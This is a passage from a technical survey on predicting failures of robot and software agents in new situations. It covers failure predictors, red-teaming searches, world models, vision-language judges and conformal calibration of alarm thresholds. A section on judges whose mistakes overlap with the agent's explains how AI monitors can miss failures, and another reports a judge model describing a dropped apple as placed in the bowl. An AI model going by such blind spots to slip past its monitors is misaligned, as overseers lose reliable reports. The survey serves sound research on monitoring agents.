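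Li and colleagues saw the same late rise when they tried two prompts about the final answer with one of the models, instead of asking how useful the next step would be, as in the main experiment. This is some evidence that the main experiment's wording wasn't what weakened the early signal.

Signs of failure appear earlier in some other settings. When three of the models worked on command-line tasks, their confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because commands change files, so an early mistake is harder to recover from than a fruitless search. A separate model that checked the web searches for repeated failures scored 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for the searching model's own confidence.

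Sometimes a run's outcome is still undecided just before the last step. Gill and colleagues took medical runs that were complete except for the final diagnosis and had the agent make that diagnosis ten more times. Depending on the agent, 17% to 34% of the runs gave a real mixture of right and wrong answers, so no predictor could have determined in advance how those runs would end.

Failures may also become harder to predict as agents improve. Among the 17 models on assistant tasks, within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in many ways, so ability may not explain the gap.

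### Labelling the step where a run went wrong

A predictor can also raise alarms too early if it is trained with every step of a failed run labelled as a failure, as in *SAFE*. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the first serious error that the agent never corrected, which it calls the key step, and counts every step before it as on track. A language model found the key steps in the completed runs, and in a sample of 150, its choice was within one step of the human annotators' choice 80% of the time.

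With a threshold of 0.5, predictors trained on final outcomes stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while those trained on key steps stopped about 28%. Part of this drop could come from lower scores, because key-step labels mark fewer steps as failures. Results with a limit on false alarms are more informative. When Pan and colleagues allowed false alarms on at most 20% of successful runs, their best predictors caught about 44% of failures at or after the key step. They chose each threshold using the same runs on which they reported the result, so a threshold set in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

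The predictors also worked about as well on a new category of website, such as travel or health, as on a familiar one. But these tests again pooled steps from many tasks, so they don't show how well the predictors compare attempts at the same task.

### A better test

These problems suggest a protocol for testing whether a predictor can detect failing runs in new situations:

1. Withhold whole tasks and whole conditions, both from training and from the choice of settings. Starting positions and random seeds should differ too, unlike in the OpenVLA experiment with the blocked camera view.
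2. Compare the predictor with a baseline that has no access to the run. The baseline can use the task description, any difficulty rating and the identity of the agent. A second baseline should add the number of steps so far.
3. Have the agent attempt each test task several times, and compute the AUROC within tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues weight each task by its number of failure–success pairs, so a task with five of each counts for 25 pairs and one with nine failures and one success for 9. The results should also state how many tasks had both outcomes.
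4. Fix the alarm threshold beforehand, using other tasks, and report both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. The predictor should make its judgments after a set number of steps. "A quarter of the way through" is unsuitable because it depends on when the run will end. In one reconstructed monitor, this leak raised the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.63. If the alarm triggers a retry, the test should also compare success rates with the same number of attempts without the monitor.
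5. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose an agent makes 50 attempts at each of ten tasks, and 70% of the variation in outcomes lies between tasks, roughly as in the collection of assistant runs. For estimating the overall failure rate, those 500 attempts are worth only about 500 / (1 + 49 × 0.7), or 14, independent ones.

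## What can make up for missing feedback?

A better test shows the owner how far to trust her predictor on a new task, but it doesn't improve the predictor. If she has no labels from watering plants, she needs another source of information about that task. Researchers have tried some methods that produce new evidence about the agent, and others that rely on an assumption to apply the existing evidence to the new task.

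| Method | What it adds | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Seek labels in chosen situations | New outcomes | The search looks in the right places |
| Ask people about imagined situations | New judgments of what is acceptable | The imagined situations are realistic |
| Alter existing data | No new outcomes | The alteration shows how the agent would fare |
| Predict consequences with a world model | Knowledge of how scenes change | The predictions hold in the new situation |
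| Let a general model judge | Labels of uncertain accuracy | The judge doesn't share the agent's mistakes |

### Searching for rare and confident errors

Confident errors are hard to find because people who check an agent's work usually start with the answers it is unsure about. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied this problem for classifiers in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. For example, a classifier trained only on black dogs and on white and brown cats will confidently call a white dog a cat. Their method sorts the confident predictions into groups that share features, such as white animals. It gets labels for a few examples from each group, then gets more for the groups where it finds errors, while still trying the others from time to time.

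Suppose there are ten groups of 100 confident predictions, and the only errors are 40 in one group. Labelling 100 predictions at random would reveal about four errors. Labelling five from each group, then 50 more from the group with the most errors so far, would reveal about 20. But if the 40 errors were spread evenly over the groups, this two-step search would do no better than random labelling. It also can't find a group that the available features don't describe.

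Searching through existing examples doesn't help when failures are so rare that nobody has recorded one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used half-trained versions of the agent, which fail often enough that their runs can train a predictor to recognize dangerous starting situations. They then tested the finished agent in those situations first. To estimate the real failure rate, they corrected for choosing dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur. With a simulated humanoid and a simulated car, the search found failures in minutes to hours instead of days. Saunders and colleagues had faced the same shortage of failures once their Pong agent improved.

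The search works to the extent that strong agents fail in the same places as weak ones. It would probably have missed the corner where the Road Runner agent learned to wait for the Coyote, because weaker agents had no reason to go there. It also requires a way to put the agent in dangerous situations without doing damage, usually a simulator.

Both methods record what the agent actually did in previously unseen situations. Their assumptions only affect the choice of situations, so a bad assumption wastes labels but doesn't make them wrong.

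### Asking about situations that haven't happened

A person can also judge a situation without the agent being in it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues introduced ReQueST, a method in which a person rates imaginary runs. ReQueST learns from recorded data how scenes begin and how they change in response to actions. It then searches for the imaginary runs whose ratings would be most informative, such as those for which several models of the person's preferences predict different ratings. The agent can therefore learn that a crash is bad without crashing. In a navigation task and a car-racing game with simulated users, the resulting model of user preferences transferred better to new starting situations than models learned with earlier methods.

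Such answers give a failure predictor only half of the information it lacks. The owner can look at an imaginary picture of water running across the floor and say that it is unacceptable, but she can't tell from the picture whether her robot would spill the water. That depends on the robot and on physics, and ReQueST gets its physics from the recorded data. If the robot has never handled a liquid, the imaginary runs may contain no spills for her to judge.

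### Editing the scene

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much a robot's success rate will fall in a new condition without running the robot there. People can be poor at guessing this. One of their grasping policies succeeded in about 65% of ordinary attempts. The rate barely changed when a person stood close to the table, but it fell to about 10% when the researchers changed the table's height by a few centimetres.

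Their method takes pictures from the start of ordinary runs and has an image-editing model change them, for instance by adding a person or turning the light blue. A second AI model discards edits that don't match the request. The method then measures how far the policy's internal features for each edited picture lie from those for the most similar training pictures. The prediction is

success rate in the new condition ≈ share of edited pictures with a distance of at most τ.

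The researchers set τ so that the formula gives the right answer for ordinary pictures. If the success rate is 65%, for example, 65% of the ordinary pictures have to fall within τ.

They tested the predictions in more than 500 real attempts across twelve new conditions and two policies. For comparison, they applied the formula to real pictures from the new conditions.

| Policy | Pictures | Rank correlation with true success rates | Average error |
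|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of motion planning and a learned policy | Edited | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| The same | Real | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Learned policy only | Edited | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| The same | Real | 0.8 | 0.21 |

With about 20 attempts per condition, the measured success rates are uncertain. If the true rate is 50%, the measured rate will be off by about 0.09 on average by chance. An average error of 0.10 is therefore about as good as this test could show, while 0.19 suggests that some of the predictions themselves were wrong. Real pictures didn't give better predictions than edited ones, but each condition had only about 20 real pictures, compared with 100 edited ones.

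The edited pictures contain no new outcomes, but they show how the policy represents a blue-lit table, which the owner could not have learned from her labels. Predicting a success rate from this requires assuming that the robot fails about as often as the scene looks unfamiliar to it. This assumption worked fairly well for these twelve conditions, but it would be wrong for a robot that handles unfamiliar purple plates perfectly. The method also can't predict the effect of changes that don't show in the picture, such as a heavier object. Because it uses only the first picture of each run and predicts an average, it can identify hard conditions but not which attempts will fail.

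Recognizing hard conditions is enough to decide where to collect data. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where they predicted the hybrid policy would do worst, then retrained it. Success rates rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lighting and background colours for which they had collected no data. This is a modern version of the search for useful labels, in which edited pictures are used to guess where the robot is weak and the new data come from the real robot.

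### Altering recorded runs

For software agents, an engineer could change one step in a recorded run and add the result to the training data, but the run's original label may no longer be correct. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changed an action or a tool's response in recorded runs of multi-agent systems, let the agents continue from there and checked the outcomes. Of the continuations that came from failed runs, 85.7% succeeded. Keeping the original labels would have taught the predictor that these successful runs were failures.

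Even with correct labels, adding the 326 edited and rechecked runs to the training data slightly worsened predictions on withheld runs, compared with training on the original runs for the same amount of computation. Zhang and colleagues found that the language model encoded the edited runs much like the originals, so they may have offered little variety. Altered robot scenes worked better in SAFECAST, but there too the researchers reran the policy and labelled each new run.

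*Dream2Discern* therefore alters the predictor and leaves the runs and labels unchanged. At each training step, it searches for a small change to the predictor's weights that makes the current predictions worse. It then trains the predictor to give the right answers despite that change. The table gives AUROC for two sizes of the underlying language model. AFTraj-2K contains runs on mathematics, coding and tool use, and its test runs come from the same collection as the training runs. StepShield contains safety incidents, and its test incidents come from templates absent from the training data.

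| Test | Model size | No changes to weights | Random changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFTraj-2K | 4 billion | 0.950 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| AFTraj-2K | 8 billion | 0.937 | 0.946 | 0.962 |
| StepShield | 4 billion | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| StepShield | 8 billion | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The harmful changes help in all four comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.1 points, but the smallest gains are no larger than the variation between training runs with different random seeds. Any real improvement comes from making better use of the same labels, as smaller probes and balanced labels did for language models. If the original runs contain no sign of a kind of failure, changing the predictor's weights can't add that information.

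### Predicting what happens next

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot makes a given movement. It can learn this from recordings without failure labels, which are much easier to collect than labeled ones. A failure predictor could then evaluate the predicted outcome. For example, it could use the prediction that tilting a full watering can will spill water, even if nobody has given feedback on the robot's watering.

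*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a video model already trained on a very large amount of internet video. It adds a component, trained on recordings of the robot, that predicts the features of upcoming images from recent images and the robot's planned movements. A small network converts the sequence of predictions into a failure score. Like *SAFE*, this network learns from labels of whether each whole run succeeded.

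Predicting consequences helped most on simulated household tasks that took more than 8,000 steps on average, such as fetching hot dogs and cooking them in a microwave. *Foresight* had an AUROC of 0.76 on these tasks, compared with 0.72 for the best version of *SAFE*. On the much shorter LIBERO tasks, it scored 0.89, slightly below *SAFE*'s 0.91. *Foresight* split the runs into training and test sets at random, and every test task also appeared in training, so the results don't show whether predicting consequences helps with new tasks.

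The predictor was tested on new policies. Three policies controlled the same kind of robot arm in simple tidying tasks, and the table gives the predictor's AUROC.

| Policy being monitored | Predictor trained on the same policy | Predictor trained on another policy |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.93 | 0.94 (π0.5), 0.92 (SmolVLA) |
| SmolVLA | 0.79 | 0.67 (π0.5) |
| π0.5 | 0.87 | 0.56 (ACT) |

A predictor trained on any of the three policies predicts ACT's failures well. Part of the reason may be that one of ACT's tasks was far harder than the others. But ranking its attempts only by each task's success rate would give an AUROC of 0.71, well below the predictor's 0.94, so the predictor must also have learned something else. A predictor trained on ACT barely transfers to π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because π0.5 can recover from mistakes. If it misses the toy lion, it may pick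 up the banana and then come back for the lion. A predictor trained only on ACT's runs has learned that missing the lion means failure. Even if the world model predicts the next movement correctly, the predictor still needs labels to learn whether that movement leads to failure.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can also be wrong about what happens next, especially in situations its recordings don't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car that has to avoid two zones. The training data contain no recordings of the car entering one of them. If the car drives into that zone, the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe place outside. A failure predictor that judged this predicted outcome would miss the failure.

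Looking for unfamiliar outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because the wrongly predicted outcome looks perfectly familiar. Seo and colleagues instead check whether the prediction itself is reliable. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much they disagree, beyond the random variation that each of them expects. Their safety margin is

margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}.

Here ℓ(z) is negative if the predicted state z looks like a known failure, u is the disagreement between the networks, ε is the largest accepted disagreement, and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the predicted state looks like a known failure or the networks disagree too much. Before each movement, a filter estimates whether the robot could keep the margin positive afterwards. If not, the filter replaces the movement with a safer one.

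In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Movements replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model without a check for disagreement | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model with the check | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, with a cruder measure of disagreement | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

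The check prevents a third of the remaining failures, but the filter replaces five times as many movements, and most of the prevented failures become unfinished attempts. The last row uses a measure that doesn't separate missing knowledge from random variation. This measure makes the filter so cautious that the robot finishes less often than with no filter.

In another test, Seo and colleagues trained the car's world model only on safe runs, so everything outside its experience was dangerous. The filter recognized 95% of the unsafe states when it used disagreement, compared with 56% when it only checked whether the predicted states were unusual. Disagreement is therefore good at revealing where the world model lacks experience, but the test doesn't show that unfamiliar situations are dangerous in general, because it was designed so that they all were.

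The method therefore treats unfamiliar situations as failures without supplying the missing knowledge about them. This is a sensible precaution around a stack of blocks, but it would stop the household robot from ever trying to water a plant. The method also can't detect mistakes that all the networks share, and Seo and colleagues warn that a world model may be wrong even about familiar situations.

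### A general model as judge

Vision-language models are trained on far more images and text than any robot dataset contains. If such a model can judge from a video whether the robot succeeded in watering the plants, the owner gets a label for a new task without any work. Engineers already use these judgments to train robots and to decide when a robot should try again.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) measured how often such judges are right on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Each judge received the instruction and the recording. The table gives balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The average excludes one source that contains only failures.

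| Judge | Average over 13 sources | Assembling small parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian, trained to detect robot failures | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| I-FailSense, trained to detect robot failures | 0.50 | 0.49 |

These are not the strongest models available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Accuracy seems to depend more on the kind of evidence needed than on the kind of robot. Judges do well when they only have to see which object moved, but badly when success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole. Cropping the video to the decisive area raised the best judge's average by 2.3 points, but that judge remained unreliable on assembly.

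Suppose a judge is wrong about 23% of successes and 23% of failures, and the robot fails in 20 of 100 attempts at watering the plants. The judge will label about 34 attempts as failures, but only about 15 of those will be real failures. If the owner knew both error rates, she could correct the total. But the same judge's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 across the sources, so she can't assume its error rates elsewhere apply to her plants. If the mistakes in the labels are random, a failure predictor mostly just needs more labels. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the predictor learns them too. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that it tended to treat unclear videos as successes. In one case, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the reasoning described the apple as being in the bowl. They describe this as an informal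 reading, not a measurement.

One possible remedy is to train a judge specifically on robot failures. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) creates training examples by pairing a video of a successful attempt with the wrong instruction, such as "lift the blue block" when the robot lifts the red one. The mismatch is a failure by definition, so nobody has to label it. These examples target the kind of failure in which the robot confidently waters the wrong plant.

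After training on one simulator, the judge was right about 90% of the time on new videos from it. It also detected 89% of the failures from a second simulator, about 85% of which were control errors, such as an incomplete grasp, a wrong rotation or a wrong order of actions. The 89% is weak evidence of transfer, because the second test contained only failures and a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%. On real recordings, where half of the instructions were wrong, the judge's accuracy was only 56% to 62%. By the paper's definition of a positive example, it recognized about 30% of the successes and flagged the rest as failures. After some training on real recordings, its accuracy rose to between 71% and 74%, while a general model without that training reached 75%.

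*FailBench* also found that all five specialized judges did worse than the general models they were built from, although for two the difference was tiny. One of the judges, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 81%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, and it answered "failure" almost every time.

General models can also judge software agents from a written record. *Dream2Discern* compares a trained predictor with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on the labelled runs. On AFTraj-2K, Claude's AUROC was 0.709, far below the trained predictor's 0.958. On StepShield, which has new types of incident, Claude scored 0.956 and the trained predictor 0.940. General knowledge may help more when the labels don't match the test. But StepShield's safety incidents may just be easier to recognize than a mistake in a calculation.

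### When judge and agent make the same mistakes

A judge is most useful when it is right about the attempts the agent fails. Suppose the robot fails in 20 of 100 attempts and the judge misjudges ten of the 100, giving it an accuracy of 90%. The judge misses two of the failures if its mistakes are spread evenly across the attempts, but ten if they are all on failed attempts.

There is evidence of such overlap among language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. It found that judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A more capable judge therefore isn't necessarily more independent.

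For robots, *FailBench* measures how often judges make the same mistakes. On average, 28% of the mistakes made by at least one of two judges are made by both. Navasardyan and colleagues take this as a sign that judges mostly err on different attempts. But the two best judges are both wrong on about 11% of attempts, compared with the roughly 6% expected if their mistakes were independent. This is probably why a majority vote of the three best judges was only two points better than the best judge alone.

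A judge could share more or fewer of the robot policy's mistakes than this. Many policies are built on vision-language models, so if the policy mistakes a fern for a palm, the judge may well do the same. To find out, the owner would have to grade some of the robot's attempts herself and check whether the judge catches the failures.

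## What do statistical guarantees cover in a new situation?

Once the owner has graded some of the robot's attempts, she can use them to set an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor. But it requires the next attempt to resemble the graded ones in a precise sense, and a new task will usually break that condition. Methods that relax the condition need grades from the new situation or knowledge of how it differs from the old one.

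### A threshold from successful runs

Suppose the owner has 19 successful rollouts that weren't used to train the predictor, each with one failure score. She wants at most 10% of future successes to trigger an alarm. Conformal calibration sorts the 19 scores and sets the threshold at the 18th smallest. The alarm sounds when a new score exceeds the threshold.

To see why this works, add the score of the next successful rollout to the other 19. Exchangeability means that all orderings of the 20 scores are equally likely, so without ties the new score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 20. It triggers an alarm only at rank 19 or 20, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. For n successes and a target rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

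k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties can only lower the false-alarm rate.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With ten successes, the formula selects the highest score, and the false-alarm rate is 1/11, or 9%. Without it, the formula would select the ninth-lowest score, and the rate would be 2/11, or 18%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the "+ 1" and therefore describes its error level as approximate. An engineer also has to choose the scoring function without using the calibration runs, as *OGAM* (2026) notes. Otherwise those runs may have unusually low scores, and new successes would then exceed the threshold too often.

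A failure predictor scores the robot at every step, so it has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of 100 steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99% of successful runs would contain at least one. The ranking argument therefore needs a single number for each run. The simplest choice, according to *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, is the run's highest score, but this is conservative because one difficult moment can raise the threshold for the whole run. *SAFE* and Xu and colleagues instead average the scores of successful runs at each step and rank runs by how far their scores rise above that average. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence over time against a barrier certificate, a function meant to show that a system stays safe. If the certificate is valid, the probability of any alarm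 during an episode is at most α.

None of this limits the miss rate. A predictor that gave every rollout a random score would meet the 10% limit on false alarms and miss 90% of failures. On the robot's eleventh task, where every score fell to a quarter of its usual value, the alarm never went off, so it raised no false alarms but missed every failure.

### A threshold from failures

To limit misses, the owner has to rank failures instead. With 19 recorded failures, she sets the alarm to sound at or above the second-lowest of their scores. The alarm misses a new failure only if it has the lowest or second-lowest score of the 20, which again has a probability of 10%. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so if successes and failures have similar scores, the alarm will sound in most successful runs.

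With nine failures, she has to use the lowest score as the threshold, which gives a miss rate of 1/10. With eight, even that threshold gives 1/9, or about 11%, so the only fixed rule certain to meet the target is to sound the alarm every time.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for driver warnings and robot grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. Their version is slightly more cautious and needs ten failures for a 10% target. They also considered randomized rules. With four failures, the owner could sound the alarm in a random half of attempts, whatever the score, and use the lowest failure score as the threshold in the other half. The miss rate would be half of 1/5, or 10%. But Luo and colleagues prove that any such rule that uses only the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)ε, where n is the number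 of failures and ε is the permitted miss rate. With four failures and a 10% limit, the minimum is 50%.

In most of Luo and colleagues' experiments, about 50 dangerous examples were enough, and in many, false alarms affected less than 1% of safe situations. They argue that it would therefore be practical for an engineer to collect a new calibration set after a distribution shift. To do the same, the owner would have to watch the robot fail at watering the plants at least nine times.

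*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to human feedback. A person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The system stores the states where this happened and raises an alarm whenever the robot comes close to one of them. It sets the alarm distance by ranking the distances between the stored states. The guarantee holds for any measure of distance, but a poor measure causes more false alarms.

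In a simulated test, a quadcopter hit obstacles in 52% of its original runs. Feldman and colleagues recorded 25 such failures and set the permitted miss rate to 20%, which limits the chance of a crash without warning to about 0.2 × 0.52, or 10%. The quadcopter had no collisions in 50 new runs with the warning system, although the alarm sounded often. The guarantee assumes that new failures come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it doesn't cover a new type of failure. They therefore recommend starting the recorded runs under the conditions expected in use.

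### What an average can hide

The 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. If many owners each recorded 19 independent successes and used the 18th score as the threshold, their false-alarm rates would average 10%, but about 42% of the owners would have a rate above 10%, and 8% would have one above 20%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) shows the same effect in a small artificial example, where conformal calibration met its target on average but many of the individual predictors did not.

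An owner who wants confidence in her own threshold needs more data. If she sets it at the highest score from 29 independent successes, she can be 95% confident that her false-alarm rate is at most 10%. If the true rate were higher, all 29 scores would have to fall in the lowest 90% of the distribution, which has only a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of happening. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar binomial calculation to choose thresholds for groups of robots. It also points out that changing the robots' control policy can invalidate the guarantee, because the new policy may change the distribution of scores.

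Errors may also come in clusters. Luo and colleagues compare a single driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, with a company that runs a large fleet. Even if a warning system is unlikely to miss any given dangerous situation, it can fail to warn many of the company's cars at the same time. Luo and colleagues found little correlation between errors in two real driving datasets, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

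The 10% limit also applies to an average across different kinds of attempt. Suppose watering plants makes up 5% of the successful attempts, both in the calibration set and in use. The alarm could interrupt every successful watering and still meet the limit, as long as it interrupted only about 5% of the other successes.

### When the new case is a new task

For a task with no calibration runs, even the average guarantee usually no longer holds. Agia restricts the guarantee for one of his robot monitors to cases without distribution shift. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that a false-alarm guarantee may not strictly hold in use for ordinary reasons, such as a changed environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware or drifting sensors. As described earlier, *SAFE* exceeded its intended false-alarm rate on new tasks in three of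 five tests, and on a real robot Xu and colleagues' thresholds sometimes flagged nearly every successful run.

Park and colleagues also set thresholds on familiar tasks, and write that exchangeability holds only "approximately" for new ones. They found that the scores of successful runs followed similar patterns on familiar and new tasks. This is useful evidence that their thresholds carried over, but they could make the comparison only because they had labels from the new tasks. Rajaprakash and colleagues add altered runs to the calibration data without assuming that these are exchangeable with the originals. The altered runs may be closer to what the robot will encounter, but no theorem guarantees the resulting error rate.

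To get a guarantee that covers a new task, the owner has to rank tasks instead of attempts. Suppose she has 13 labelled tasks that she didn't use to train the predictor. For each task, she finds the lowest threshold that keeps its false-alarm rate at 10% or less, and she sets the alarm at the highest of these 13 thresholds. If the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, the chance that it needs a higher threshold is 1/14, or 7%. With 13 tasks, this method can't guarantee a lower chance unless the alarm never sounds. Repeating each task a thousand times would measure the thresholds more precisely, but it wouldn't lower the 7%, which depends on the number of tasks.

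*SAFE* used 13 tasks on a real robot but trained the predictor on ten of them. Ranking the remaining three could not support a bound below 1/4. Such a bound also requires the tasks to be exchangeable, which is doubtful if the owner labelled the easiest chores first and now wants help with something harder.

### Error bounds for new environments

Farid and colleagues avoid the shortage of examples by generating thousands of environments in simulation. In one experiment, a drone has to fly past obstacles, and a failure predictor processes its depth images and makes it land if a collision seems likely. Each arrangement of obstacles is an environment and counts as one example, however many images the drone records there. The method assumes that training environments and new ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, which can be unknown.

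Its guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a collection of randomly weighted predictors. P is the collection before training on N environments, and Q is the collection afterwards. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training environments,

expected error in a new environment ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N)).

The term KL(Q‖P) measures how far training moved the collection, so a predictor that adapted strongly to its training environments gets a weaker guarantee. Farid and colleagues first trained P on 10,000 environments, so that Q would not have to move far from P, and then used another 10,000 to compute the bound. With δ at 5%, the square root adds at least 2 percentage points to the bound for 10,000 environments and would add at least 17 for 100.

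The table shows how often the drone crashed without the predictor and how often the predictor was wrong, counting misses and false alarms together.

| Obstacles | Crashes without the predictor | Guaranteed limit on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors in 15 real flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Some hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 13.3% |

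The limits are informative, because always guessing the more common outcome would be wrong 25% and 49% of the time. They strictly apply only to the simulated environments, not to real flights. In a second experiment, with a robot arm grasping mugs, the real-world error rate in one of three settings was 13.3%, slightly above its limit of 13.0%. This could be due to chance, since there were only 30 attempts, or to a difference between simulation and reality.

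A limit on total errors can be misleading when failures are rare. In an example from Farid and colleagues, the predictor with the lowest total error never predicts a failure if at least 87.5% of attempts succeed. They therefore derive separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, which depend on having enough examples of the rarer outcome. They expect difficulty with policies that succeed 99.9% of the time, and leave environments from a different distribution to future work.

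The guarantee covers new arrangements of obstacles if they are generated in the same way as the earlier ones. For the household robot, this would be like moving to another home chosen at random from the same population. The guarantee wouldn't cover a task that the robot had never attempted in any of those homes.

### Weighting the calibration runs

If the owner knows how the new conditions differ from the old ones, she can weight the calibration scores to account for the difference. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each score in proportion to a density ratio, which measures how many times as common that kind of situation is in use as in calibration. The new attempt also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown score as infinitely high. The threshold is the lowest score at which the weights, added from the lowest score up, reach 1 − α of the total.

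Suppose one of the owner's 19 successful runs took place at night, and half of the robot's future successes will be at night. If night-time runs make up 5% of the calibration distribution, each daytime score gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and each night-time score gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. When the robot starts a new attempt at night, that attempt carries 34% of the total weight. The 19 recorded scores carry the other 66%, which is less than the required 90%, so the alarm never sounds.

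This satisfies the limit on false alarms but catches no night-time failures. She would need about 90 successes in the same proportions before the alarm could sound at night. If she had instead weighted failures to limit misses, the same shortage of night-time data would have made the alarm sound every time.

*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that weighting the calibration data reduces the effective sample size, which makes the actual error rate vary more from one calibration set to the next. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows how to choose weights for either covariate shift or label shift when the ratio is known. Engineers have to estimate the ratio for camera images, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of evaluating such quantities in high dimensions has held back practical use. Weighting can't be used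 for a task that has no calibration runs.

### Paying a penalty for the difference

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) offers a bound that holds without exchangeability but gets weaker as the new case departs from the old ones. In a simple form,

false-alarm rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢ × dᵢ.

The engineer chooses the weights wᵢ in advance, for example giving more weight to recent runs if the robot's joints are wearing out. Each dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if we swapped calibration run i with the new run. It is a total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

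With 19 equally weighted runs, each weight is 1/20. The limit rises from 10% to 19.5% if every distance is 0.1, and to 105%, which rules nothing out, if every distance is 1.

The distances are between distributions of scores, not raw data. A purple plate may make the camera image look completely different, but there is no penalty if the distribution of scores stays the same. This also explains why Park and colleagues' thresholds could work on new tasks. However, the owner can't measure the distances for watering plants without successful runs of that task, so she can use the theorem to work out how much a given difference would matter, but not how large the difference is.

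### Updating the threshold during use

Another approach is to adjust the threshold as results come in. Adaptive conformal inference, which *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies to robot safety, replaces the fixed target α with a level that changes over time. Applied to false alarms, the update after each graded success is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errorₜ),

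where errorₜ is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A false alarm lowers αₜ and so raises the threshold, while a success without an alarm does the reverse. Adding up the updates over T successes gives

average false-alarm rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁ at the end) / (γT).

No alarm can sound when αₜ is zero or below, so αₜ can't fall much below zero. If αₜ starts at 10% and γ is 0.05, the average false-alarm rate after T successes exceeds 10% by at most about 3/T, which is 3 percentage points after 100 successes. This bound holds for any sequence of situations, including new tasks and changed conditions.

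The guarantee is strong because the method can meet it by silencing the alarm. In this example, three false alarms in a row would push αₜ below zero, and no alarm could then sound until the robot had succeeded at least seven more times, even if it also failed in between. An engineer could control the miss rate by updating on failures instead, but the robot would have to fail repeatedly before the average miss rate was informative. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) criticizes the standard update for responding the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe.

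Labels are also a problem because, if every alarm ends the run, the owner never finds out which alarms were false. Every success she recorded would be one without an alarm, so αₜ would keep rising and the threshold would keep falling until the alarm sounded every time. To avoid this gap in their evaluation, Farid and colleagues repeated each interrupted drone flight without the predictor. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) studies a version that leaves the level unchanged when no label arrives. Its long-run guarantee for all rounds assumes that labels are missing completely at random, which is false if alarms cause them to be missing.

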